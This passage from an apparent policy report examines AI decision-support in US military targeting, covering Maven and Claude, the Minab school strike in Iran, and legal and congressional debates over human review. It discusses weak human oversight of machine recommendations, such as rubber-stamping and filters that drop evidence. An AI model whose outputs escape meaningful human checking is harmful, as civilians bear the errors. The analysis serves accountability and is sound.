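The official position is that people will continue to make this final decision, as Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, promised on March 11, 2026. In his next sentence, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also quote, he said that AI tools could turn processes that took hours, and sometimes days, into seconds. He did not say which processes he meant or how much time the person making the final decision now has.

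Manson pointed out to Hendrix that Pentagon policy is less strict than such promises, since it requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Other commanders make a distinction similar to Cooper's. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes the view that AI should support but not control the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Under that description, a language model is only supporting the kill chain even if it leaves the flour distributor's licence out of a summary.

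### The case for the systems

Supporters of Maven point out that much of the material would otherwise go unreviewed. In 2022, the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite imagery company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. If those are working years of 250 days, keeping up would take more than 20,000 analysts. Maxar sells imagery and has an interest in stressing its volume, but the US military collects far more. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drone footage was never reviewed. In such cases, the alternative to a filter with mediocre recall is no review at all.

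Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven, said that before these tools, staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software cut the gathering to 80%, they would have nearly seven times as long for analysis. An analyst who had ten minutes for the depot file would then have more than an hour, enough time to read the licence. That benefit would disappear if commanders asked for seven times as many targets, because analysts would still have about ten minutes for each file.

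Combining systems can also prevent copying errors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. If they made a mistake in 1% of transfers, eight transfers would introduce an error into nearly 8% of cases.

The strongest published evidence of efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises by the army's 18th Airborne Corps. A Georgetown University study found that a team of about 20 using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 staff and was widely considered the most efficient in US military history. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the Maven team handled the same workload.

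This result is remarkable, though the comparison is rough. The 2003 cell worked across a wide area in a real war, where the enemy and civilians did not follow a script. The count of 20 may leave out people elsewhere who built the software and prepared its data. Most importantly, the published comparison covers workload and staffing but not how many targets either team got wrong. The exercise took place in 2023 and 2024, so it mostly shows what Maven could do before it had Claude.

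The same study described an eventual goal of helping a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A commander considering them alone would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 soldiers divided them equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Some may be trivial, such as which launcher to reload first, but at that pace a commander can hardly do more than approve what the staff and software have prepared.

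There is less evidence that the systems make targeting more accurate. Tech Brew reports military tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time as of 2024, compared with about 84% for human analysts. The models have probably improved since. But even at those rates, software can identify more objects because it can check more of them. If analysts had time to check only 500 of 10,000 objects, they would identify about 420 correctly. Maven could check all 10,000 and identify about 6,000 correctly, but it would also get about 4,000 wrong. Whether that is better depends on whether anyone catches the errors before they affect a decision.

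Some of Maven's supporters argue that it could have saved civilians. In 2021, a US drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians in Kabul, and one member of the Maven team later blamed the delay in bringing AI to drone video. He may be right, since software can spot people whom a tired analyst misses, but no one can check what an algorithm would have shown that day. Kraus thinks AI can clearly save lives in this way, but that it is unclear whether automation reduces civilian deaths overall.

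A system can also prompt a strike by detecting something people missed. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat said he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

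The software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, a human made the mistake, by misjudging what the vehicle was doing there. But without the detection, the commander might have had no decision to make.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's article, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, also compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived, using the two years on either side of December 2017. Airwars, which records civilian harm from air strikes, has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. The first three columns of the table give the figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), except for deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

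| Measure | Two years before | Two years after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the added strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly 9 of 64 to a little over 30 of 153, but with so few cases, this difference could easily be due to chance.

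The figures cannot show that Maven caused either change, and Shabibi identifies several other causes. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as areas of active hostilities in March 2017. This removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and deaths without AI.

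The comparison is harder still because the looser rules took effect about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes both strict and loose rules. Monthly strike counts would help separate the two effects. If strikes rose in the spring of 2017 and then levelled off, the rules would be the more likely cause. A second rise after December would at least be consistent with an effect of Maven.

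The "after" period is also an imperfect measure of Maven's effect, because the operators in Somalia disconnected the software at first. For part of those two years, strikes took place with Maven on the base but hardly in use. The early models also performed poorly. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that their accuracy in unfamiliar terrain was below 30% and sometimes below 10%, though these figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had collected much of their training footage.

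Shabibi is right to conclude, more modestly, that these records contain no evidence that Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians, as its advocates said it would. Palantir replied that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but gave no figures. The Pentagon's casualty counts might not show whether Maven did either, since experts told The Intercept in 2020 that the relaxed standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

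The analysis covers computer vision from 2017 to 2019, so it is not direct evidence about Claude or its successors. But a similar study of language models in Iran would face the same difficulty, because the war began, targets were chosen and Claude was used on a large scale all at the same time.

### Strikes that nobody can match to the software

Researchers could separate these causes better if they knew which strikes had used AI. In February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026) found that the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When the investigators asked about the use of AI, Central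 Command said it "did not know".

Southern Command is even less forthcoming about its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific, which began in September 2025. A spokesperson quoted in *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI* declined to say whether Maven or any other AI system had played a part, citing operational security.

Some people told Manson that Maven should make such questions easier to answer, because it tags every piece of data and lets investigators trace it through the system. If so, Central Command should have been able to find out which of the 85 targets an algorithm had flagged and which its analysts had found on their own. Either the records did not contain that information, or nobody looked it up before replying.

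## The strike on the school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, in the first hours of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. Investigators and journalists have examined this strike far more closely than any other American strike in Iran. US records still listed the building as a naval facility. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review say that Maven recommended the site for attack. It is still unclear whether a language model had any part in this, or whether the strike would have gone ahead without the software.

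### The note that never reached the target database

The school building was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that satellite images later showed new walls and a separate entrance. The reference site doc.surf adds that the compound's four security posts were gone by 2016. It also quotes Minab's mayor as saying that the compound had been closed for about 15 years and only the school still operated there. An Iranian official has an obvious interest in saying so, but if it is true, the American records were wrong about the whole base, not just one building.

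In 2019, an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and noted it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the database. Bloomberg described the analyst's note in a June 2026 report, which the Los Angeles Times carried. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the report.

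That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries. Its automated replacement is years late, and at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Old entries are not unusual. In the mid-2010s, some of the US military's target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees the database, had also paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles than to Iran's navy. President Trump then made Iran's navy a top priority of the war, so commanders suddenly wanted a kind of target that analysts had neglected for years.

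In the depot example, a filter dropped the flour distributor's licence from the file. The Minab note, by contrast, was apparently never in the file that commanders relied on, so neither a careful officer nor a language model could have found it there. A search outside the file would have been more useful, because the school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

### The attack and the death toll

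The air strikes began at about 10 a.m. on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Between 170 and 264 pupils were in the building, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported that two cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children.

Airwars (2026) identified victims by name and also counted at least 157 people killed and at least 95 wounded. Amnesty International and the local prosecutor both put the death toll at 156, Just Security puts it at 165 or more, and some press reports put it at 175.

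Amnesty found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the neighbouring compound, so a stray missile is an unlikely explanation. The UN mission also concluded that US forces had aimed at the school building. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) describes this as intentional targeting, which is true only in a narrow sense. The mission found that US forces meant to hit the building and were reckless about whether it was civilian, but it did not find that they knew it was a school.

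The mission based this finding on a failure to verify the target. Verification is part of the legal duty to take precautions. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so its conclusions about what American staff knew are inferences from outside evidence.

The UN mission reported that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). If that intelligence was recent, US forces had a new reason to attack as well as an outdated record. Both explanations could be true, because staff may have believed that the commander was somewhere in the compound and that the school was part of it. But the accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry concentrate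 on the old records, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the intelligence about the commander.

### How the explanations changed between March and September

Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Many critics suspected AI, because news of Claude's military role had just come out. US officials told The New York Times in March that investigators were looking into whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake.

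A week later, Albergotti reported the opposite view from former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign. They blamed the thousands of people who collect intelligence and compile target lists. The compound had probably been on such a list for years as a deliberate target, and analysts had either missed the school or failed to add it to the database. His sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet.

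Much of that account describes what normally happens before a strike, not what happened at Minab. Reviewers would have checked the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike and, if they noticed an anomaly, asked for a computer-vision comparison of old and new images. Albergotti's experts did not know whether anyone had asked for one. A weakness of this procedure is that the software looks for changes only if a reviewer already suspects one.

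Bloomberg's June report supported the view that people and old records were at fault, but it identified a different failure. An analyst had noticed the school, but nobody passed the information on. A simple link between two databases might have fixed this without any AI. Some targeting experts also want software to check targets automatically against public services such as Google Maps. When Bloomberg asked the Defense Intelligence Agency about the flaws in its database, a spokesperson did not address them directly and pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

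Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, told the journalists that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could hardly find people to fill targeting jobs.

In July, CNN's reporting shifted some of the blame from the people who maintained the database to those who used it. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) reports that, according to three sources, senior officials had been warned before the strike that the target database was badly out of date, and commanders had bypassed those warnings. A general warning like this gives commanders reason to recheck entries before using them, even though it does not identify which ones are wrong.

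Bloomberg's September investigation renewed attention to the software's role in the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises what people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

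The same investigation found that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. These specialists might have been more likely than another targeting analyst to find the school, because they start by looking at the civilians near a target rather than at the target's label.

Some newspapers presented this as the Pentagon's official conclusion. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), for instance, said a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike. The Pentagon has published no such finding, so for now these are the accounts of anonymous people who took part in the review. They were probably better placed to know than Albergotti's sources in March. The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because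 software can pass on a mistake that people made years earlier.

### What part Maven and Claude played

The public evidence that Maven listed the site is fairly good. It comes from people involved in the review, and it fits what officials have said about Maven's general use in Iran. But "recommended" could mean that Maven picked the school out of thousands of database entries, or that it displayed a site Central Command's planners had already chosen, with a suggested weapon beside it. In the second case, Maven would have had much less influence on the choice.

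It is not publicly known whether a language model summarised or ranked the site. The New York Times reported that Claude did not directly create targets but worked with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently played no decisive role in selecting the target. Neither report rules out that Claude summarised the site's target folder. Albergotti describes Claude's job in Maven as quickly scanning and summarising relevant documents, and a target folder consists of such documents. If Claude did summarise the folder, the date of the old record would have been the most useful detail to keep.

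The Decoder goes further, claiming that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck about that many, so if the claim is right, the school was quite possibly among Claude's suggestions. But the article may be attributing all of Maven's work to Claude.

It is also unknown whether Maven or Claude changed the outcome. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his assessment covers only the formal decision.

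### Whether the strike would have happened without the software

There is a strong case that old data and haste would have led to the strike even without language models. The wrong label was already in the records in 2019, years before Maven had language models. In 1999, US forces mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which officials blamed partly on outdated maps. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, by the newsletter writer dolos, compares this bombing to Minab. Staff were also under pressure in the weeks before the Iran war, when hundreds of new locations reportedly went onto lists of potential targets, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

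Extra human reviews might not have helped much either. If each review had a 30% chance of catching the wrong label, four independent reviews would all miss it about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). But if all four reviewers started from the same database entry and the same old images, they would tend to miss the same errors, and the chance that all four fail could be close to 70%. The images staff used for Minab were seven years old, according to The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder.

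The case for the software's influence is more about scale and timing. If staff without Maven could have prepared only 500 of the 1,000 targets for the first day, and had picked them at random, the school would have had an even chance of not being hit that day. Even a short delay could have saved most of the victims, because some parents were already hurrying to the school when the missiles struck, and a day later the building might well have been empty. But planners had weeks to prepare for this war and might have reached 1,000 targets by adding staff.

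The software may also have made the old record look newer. An analyst who opens an entry in a 1980s database has some reason to wonder when anyone last updated it, but a recommendation based on the same entry may seem current on a modern screen. The cockpit experiments suggest that people check less with an automated aid, and Bloomberg's sources describe something similar at Central Command. Shanahan had warned Albergotti in March about staff relying too much on machines and cutting human review short.

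So far, the old record is the better explanation of how the school became a possible target. Trust in Maven may help explain why nobody removed the school from the list, but so may the missing civilian-harm assessment and the decision to bypass warnings. US doctrine allows commanders to skip formal vetting of the intelligence, and it is unclear whether Central Command asked for it. A former senior intelligence official told the journalists that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

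Some of the Pentagon's internal records could separate the two explanations:

| Record | Result that would point to the software | Result that would point to old data and haste |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier versions of the first-day target list | The site appears only after Maven recommended it | Planners had chosen the site before Maven recommended it |
| Maven's log for the site, including any language-model text | Maven raised the site's rank or removed the date of the record | Maven displayed the entry unchanged |
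| Log of who opened the folder and the images | Reviewers read only the recommendation | Reviewers opened the images and still approved the site |
| Requests for vetting | Staff vetted Maven's recommendations less often than other targets | Staff skipped vetting equally often for all targets |
| Checks of the other first-day targets | Wrong labels were more common among Maven's recommendations | Wrong labels were equally common among sites that staff picked themselves |

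The last two comparisons would be the most informative, because they cover many targets instead of one. They could still be misleading if staff used Maven mainly for low-priority sites, because those sites might have older records and less vetting regardless of the software.

For the second row, investigators would also need a list of Maven's sources. If the tool with the 2019 note was among them, Maven had access to the contradiction and failed to show it. If not, even a perfect summary of Maven's data would have omitted the note. Investigators could try rerunning the February data through Maven with and without recommendations, but they would need the version from that time, including Claude, which the Pentagon has since replaced.

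### The unpublished inquiry

Reuters reported in March that an initial internal investigation had found that US forces were likely responsible. The Pentagon then moved the inquiry to a higher level, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. In May, Admiral Cooper told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

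The Pentagon had still released no findings by July. That month, lawmakers demanded them, and CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the strike. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, for a publication date. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on November 3, although it had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December, there seems to be no public version.

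## What law and policy require of the person who approves

The UN mission based its finding about Minab on a failure to verify the target. An officer who approves a strike on the depot after reading a language model's summary has the same duty to verify. International law places this duty on the people who plan an attack as well as the person who approves it. US policy on military AI has concentrated on weapons and the decision to fire, and it has few specific rules for software that filters, ranks or summarises information.

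### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Its rule of distinction requires forces to attack only military objectives, not civilians or civilian objects. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 requires forces to take constant care to spare civilians, and "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one.

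The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the Protocol, but customary law includes the same basic duties and binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) applied all three duties to the American strikes on that basis. The United States accepts that it must take feasible precautions, though it disputes some of the Protocol's details.

Because Article 57 covers those who plan as well as those who decide, it can apply to an analyst who builds the depot's folder. The 1987 commentary on the Protocol by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) accepts that commanders depend on information from others and cannot know every target personally. But it says they must ask for more information if they have even slight doubt.

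A summary that leaves out doubt can stop an officer from asking questions. Under the Protocol, forces must presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose if there is doubt. The Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual in 2023. If a language model has turned the informant's "may have kept" into a plain statement, the officer may not see that there is any doubt.

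The proportionality judgement also depends on the summary. Suppose the legal note expects two deaths among night guards, but the missing licence allows the flour distributor to run a night shift of 25 packers. A lawyer could correctly weigh two deaths against the rocket motors and still approve an unlawful strike.

### The reasonable commander

Courts try not to judge commanders with hindsight. In 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose forces had besieged Sarajevo. To assess proportionality, it asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers apply a similar "reasonable commander" standard to other targeting decisions.

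In the depot case, the legal result may depend on why the officer did not see the licence. If it was twenty-ninth in the folder and she had an hour, the information was available, and a court could ask why she stopped at the twelfth item. If the filter had dropped it, she may have acted reasonably on what she had. The question would then be whether the people who chose the filter, set its threshold and decided not to check the discarded items had done everything feasible. It is less clear whether a contractor's engineer who set the threshold months earlier, with no particular target in mind, counts as someone who "plans" an attack.

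The researcher Marta Bo argued in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that the law covers how planners set up the software. According to Bo, such platforms let planners choose their data sources, and can flag old data and prompt further checks. She argued that if someone fed the system outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions. This was a hypothetical case, because in March she thought human error was the more likely cause at Minab.

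Failing to take precautions is not automatically a war crime, because war crimes generally require intent or recklessness. Bo adds that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of either. A state must make reparation for violations even if no individual is guilty of a crime. So an officer who trusted a plausible summary might not have committed a crime, even though her government owed compensation to the packers' families.

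In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, Human Rights Watch goes further than Bo. It argues that attackers must be able to foresee how a system will perform where they use it, which requires testing beforehand. Otherwise, the person deciding has only the system's picture of the situation and cannot check whether it is right. This objection is weaker if that person can open the original reports behind a summary, but even then they cannot inspect what a filter removed earlier.

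The briefing calls on states to stop basing targeting decisions on any AI until they agree on safeguards. Existing law does not clearly require such a pause. Like AI, informants can be unreliable and hard to question, but commanders may still use their reports if they allow for these weaknesses.

The ICRC's own position is more permissive. In a 2019 paper on AI in armed conflict, it accepted that these systems can help people make decisions, but insisted that people must make the legal judgements themselves. A 2024 guest post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, not a formal position, warned that people cannot properly understand how AI systems reach their recommendations. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, compared decision-support systems with autonomous weapons and concluded that both affect the human role in targeting. The ICRC's principle permits an officer to read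 a machine's summary but does not settle how much of the folder she must also read.

### When the attacker creates the time pressure

Precautions are "feasible" if they are practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. If the lorries will leave the depot in ten minutes, reading all 34 items may not be feasible. But Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot use time pressure as an excuse if it created that pressure by choosing a fast, AI-enabled way of fighting.

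The pace in Iran gives this argument some practical importance. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said under oath that US forces had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, as Task & Purpose confirmed. That is one target every 2.9 minutes on average. Ten officers sharing the approvals around the clock would have had about 29 minutes for each target, although staff may have checked many of the targets before the war.

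Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) adds that, according to the declaration, a government version of xAI's Grok contributed to the Maven workflows behind those strikes. Therefore, Claude may not have been the only language model involved in the war.

Human Rights Watch's argument is most convincing for a target like the depot, which will still be there next week. A commander could reply that a fast opening attack destroys missiles before the enemy can launch them, and that this is one of the circumstances that determine what is feasible. No court seems to have ruled on how this argument applies to AI.

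Faster software could also make the duty more demanding. If a program can check every building on a target list against public maps and websites in an hour, a headquarters will find it hard to argue that the check was not feasible. Forces that buy software to find targets quickly may therefore have to use it to look for civilians too.

### Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapon systems, in 2012 and revised it in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that this phrase has lacked a clear definition. According to the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026), broader human decisions about where and how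 to use a weapon may be enough, so a person does not necessarily have to approve each target.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. It may find possible targets, point them out to the operator and help prioritise them, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. These rules apply to weapon systems, so a language model that summarises the depot's folder appears to fall outside them. Even for weapons the directive covers, the definitions depend on who selects the target, not on how well informed that person is.

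The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon extend its policies, including the directive, to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, defence analyst Bryan Clark called this a "big change". Both the proposal and his comment support the reading that the directive does not already cover such systems.

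Staff must still follow ordinary targeting rules and the law of war when they use software that the directive doesn't cover. A 2024 White House memorandum also sets guardrails for AI in national security, including testing. But the Brennan Center points out that agencies can waive these safeguards, for example if following them would create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

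The Pentagon's current AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026, puts more emphasis on speed. One of its seven priority projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for battle management and decision support. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reported that the strategy had "apparently" removed the requirement for human judgement. However, the Arms Control Association still described the requirement as established policy that summer, so it probably remains formally in force.

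The Pentagon may be less able to enforce its policies than before. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon halved the staff of the office that oversees much of its operational testing, and the Arms Control Association says the latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, but lawmakers learn little from these notices about software the directive doesn't cover.

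### The proposals in Congress

Most of the 2026 proposals that could become law are in the two chambers' versions of the annual defence policy act. Several members also introduced bills of their own. The proposals differ in how much of the preparation they would cover:

| Proposal | Main subject | Relevance to work before approval |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting | Training to question AI outputs, and records of target-selection data and logic |
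| House defence bill, section 1524 | Autonomous weapons and AI that influences decisions on force | New Pentagon policy on testing, human responsibility and audits, including for target development |
| Senator Gillibrand's bill | Oversight of military AI | Extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs |
| Senator Slotkin's bill | Bans on certain uses, such as nuclear launch | Little, because it relies almost entirely on these bans |
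| Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act | Lethal strikes by autonomous or AI-enabled weapons | Little, because it concerns the strike itself |

The House provision comes closest to covering the language model in the depot example, because it names target development and planning. But it would require the Pentagon to write a policy without specifying much of what the policy must say. The Pentagon could comply with detailed rules on missed evidence or with a general instruction to use good judgement.

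The Senate bill requires that commanders be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", which includes supervising a system, intervening and stopping it. These powers are more useful for controlling a missile in flight than for overseeing a summary. An officer may be able to stop a strike at any moment but see no reason to, because the licence that would have given her one is missing from her folder. The requirement to keep records could help investigators, provided the records include what the filter discarded.

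Just Security concluded that the Senate bills do not address how AI can introduce risk before the decision to engage a target. None of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. The Senate's rule on nuclear weapons has a similar gap. It would ban AI from the decision to launch them but not from choosing their targets, which Gillibrand had proposed banning in a separate bill, according to the Arms Control Association.

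The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the defence policy act by its bill number in mid-November, and there seems to be no public sign that the act had become law by early December. Congress typically votes on the final compromise in December or January.

On September 16, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body, that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (reported in Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). In its hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the commission expressly included decision-support systems and asked whether existing law was sufficient.

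The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and an ethics centre at the University of Massachusetts Boston. None came from the Pentagon, Palantir or a company that builds language models. The hearing put the objection on record in Congress, but without such witnesses could not establish how officers actually review targets in Maven.

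### Anthropic's limits and "any lawful use"

A company can restrict by contract uses of its model that the law allows. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept prohibitions on "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the court's opinion. In January, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk.

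Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare would not normally have prevented Claude from summarising or ranking targets. The company objected to weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. An officer who reads a summary and approves a strike is involved, even if she checks very little. Claude was already in use inside Maven while Anthropic's terms contained this limit, and public accounts of the dispute do not report that Anthropic considered that use a breach.

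The surveillance limit applies to filtering and summarising only when the data is about Americans. The Brennan Center explains that Anthropic particularly wanted to stop the military from using Claude to analyse large purchased datasets, such as location and financial records. The limit would restrict a search for suspicious patterns in the movements of millions of Americans, but not the same search of the movements of people living near the depot.

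One reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected officials and courts should decide what the armed forces may do, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. But a contract that permits "any lawful use" is only as protective as the law. It allows ranking, summarising and drafting strike options, and US law has few specific standards for how well a person must check the results. Human Rights Watch reports that OpenAI accepted that wording soon after Anthropic refused it.

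Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had used two separate legal designations. A federal judge in San Francisco found one unlawful in August, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems presented a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review. The appeals court ruled on whether the department could exclude Claude, not on how far an officer may rely on any language model.

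### Whether approval is enough

Many military experts hold that responsibility stays clear as long as a human decides. Just Security criticizes current safeguards but agrees that commanders and states remain legally responsible whether or not they use AI. David Deptula, a retired general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the standard that matters is whether commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force.

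A practical advantage of this view is that an officer who knows she must answer for a strike has a reason to demand better evidence. She would have less reason to check the summary if the law let her blame it.

Critics reply that formal responsibility does not prevent mistakes. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to ensure that the people who approve strikes have enough time and information and do not act as a rubber stamp. Just Security doubts that control is meaningful if operators approve a system's output without checking the data and assumptions behind it. The cockpit experiments partly support this concern, because people often failed to check an automated aid even when they could.

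These positions are partly compatible, because an officer can be fully responsible for a strike and still have had no realistic way to notice an error. The NSCAI, a US national commission on AI, concluded in 2021 that forces can use AI-enabled weapons lawfully with a human's authorisation, but only if the systems are "properly designed and tested". So even this influential case for human authorisation depends on design and testing done long before the approval.

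The harder disagreement is over whether an approval should count if the officer could not have checked the evidence herself. A strict rule against such approvals would also cause problems for human staffs, because commanders have always relied on summaries they could not fully verify. Critics therefore need a reason to treat a language model's summary differently from a staff officer's.

A staff officer has her own legal duties, and investigators can question her about why she left the licence out. Clark points out that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. A language model has no legal duties and cannot be punished, but the people who select, test and configure it do have duties if they help plan attacks. Replacing the staff officer with a model therefore need not leave a gap in responsibility if investigators can identify those people.

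The current proposals would do more to identify the officer who approves a strike. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, for example, would require a designated commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. None of the bills Just Security compared appears to require a named person to be accountable for what a filter leaves out.

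## Ways to check the filter and keep human review independent

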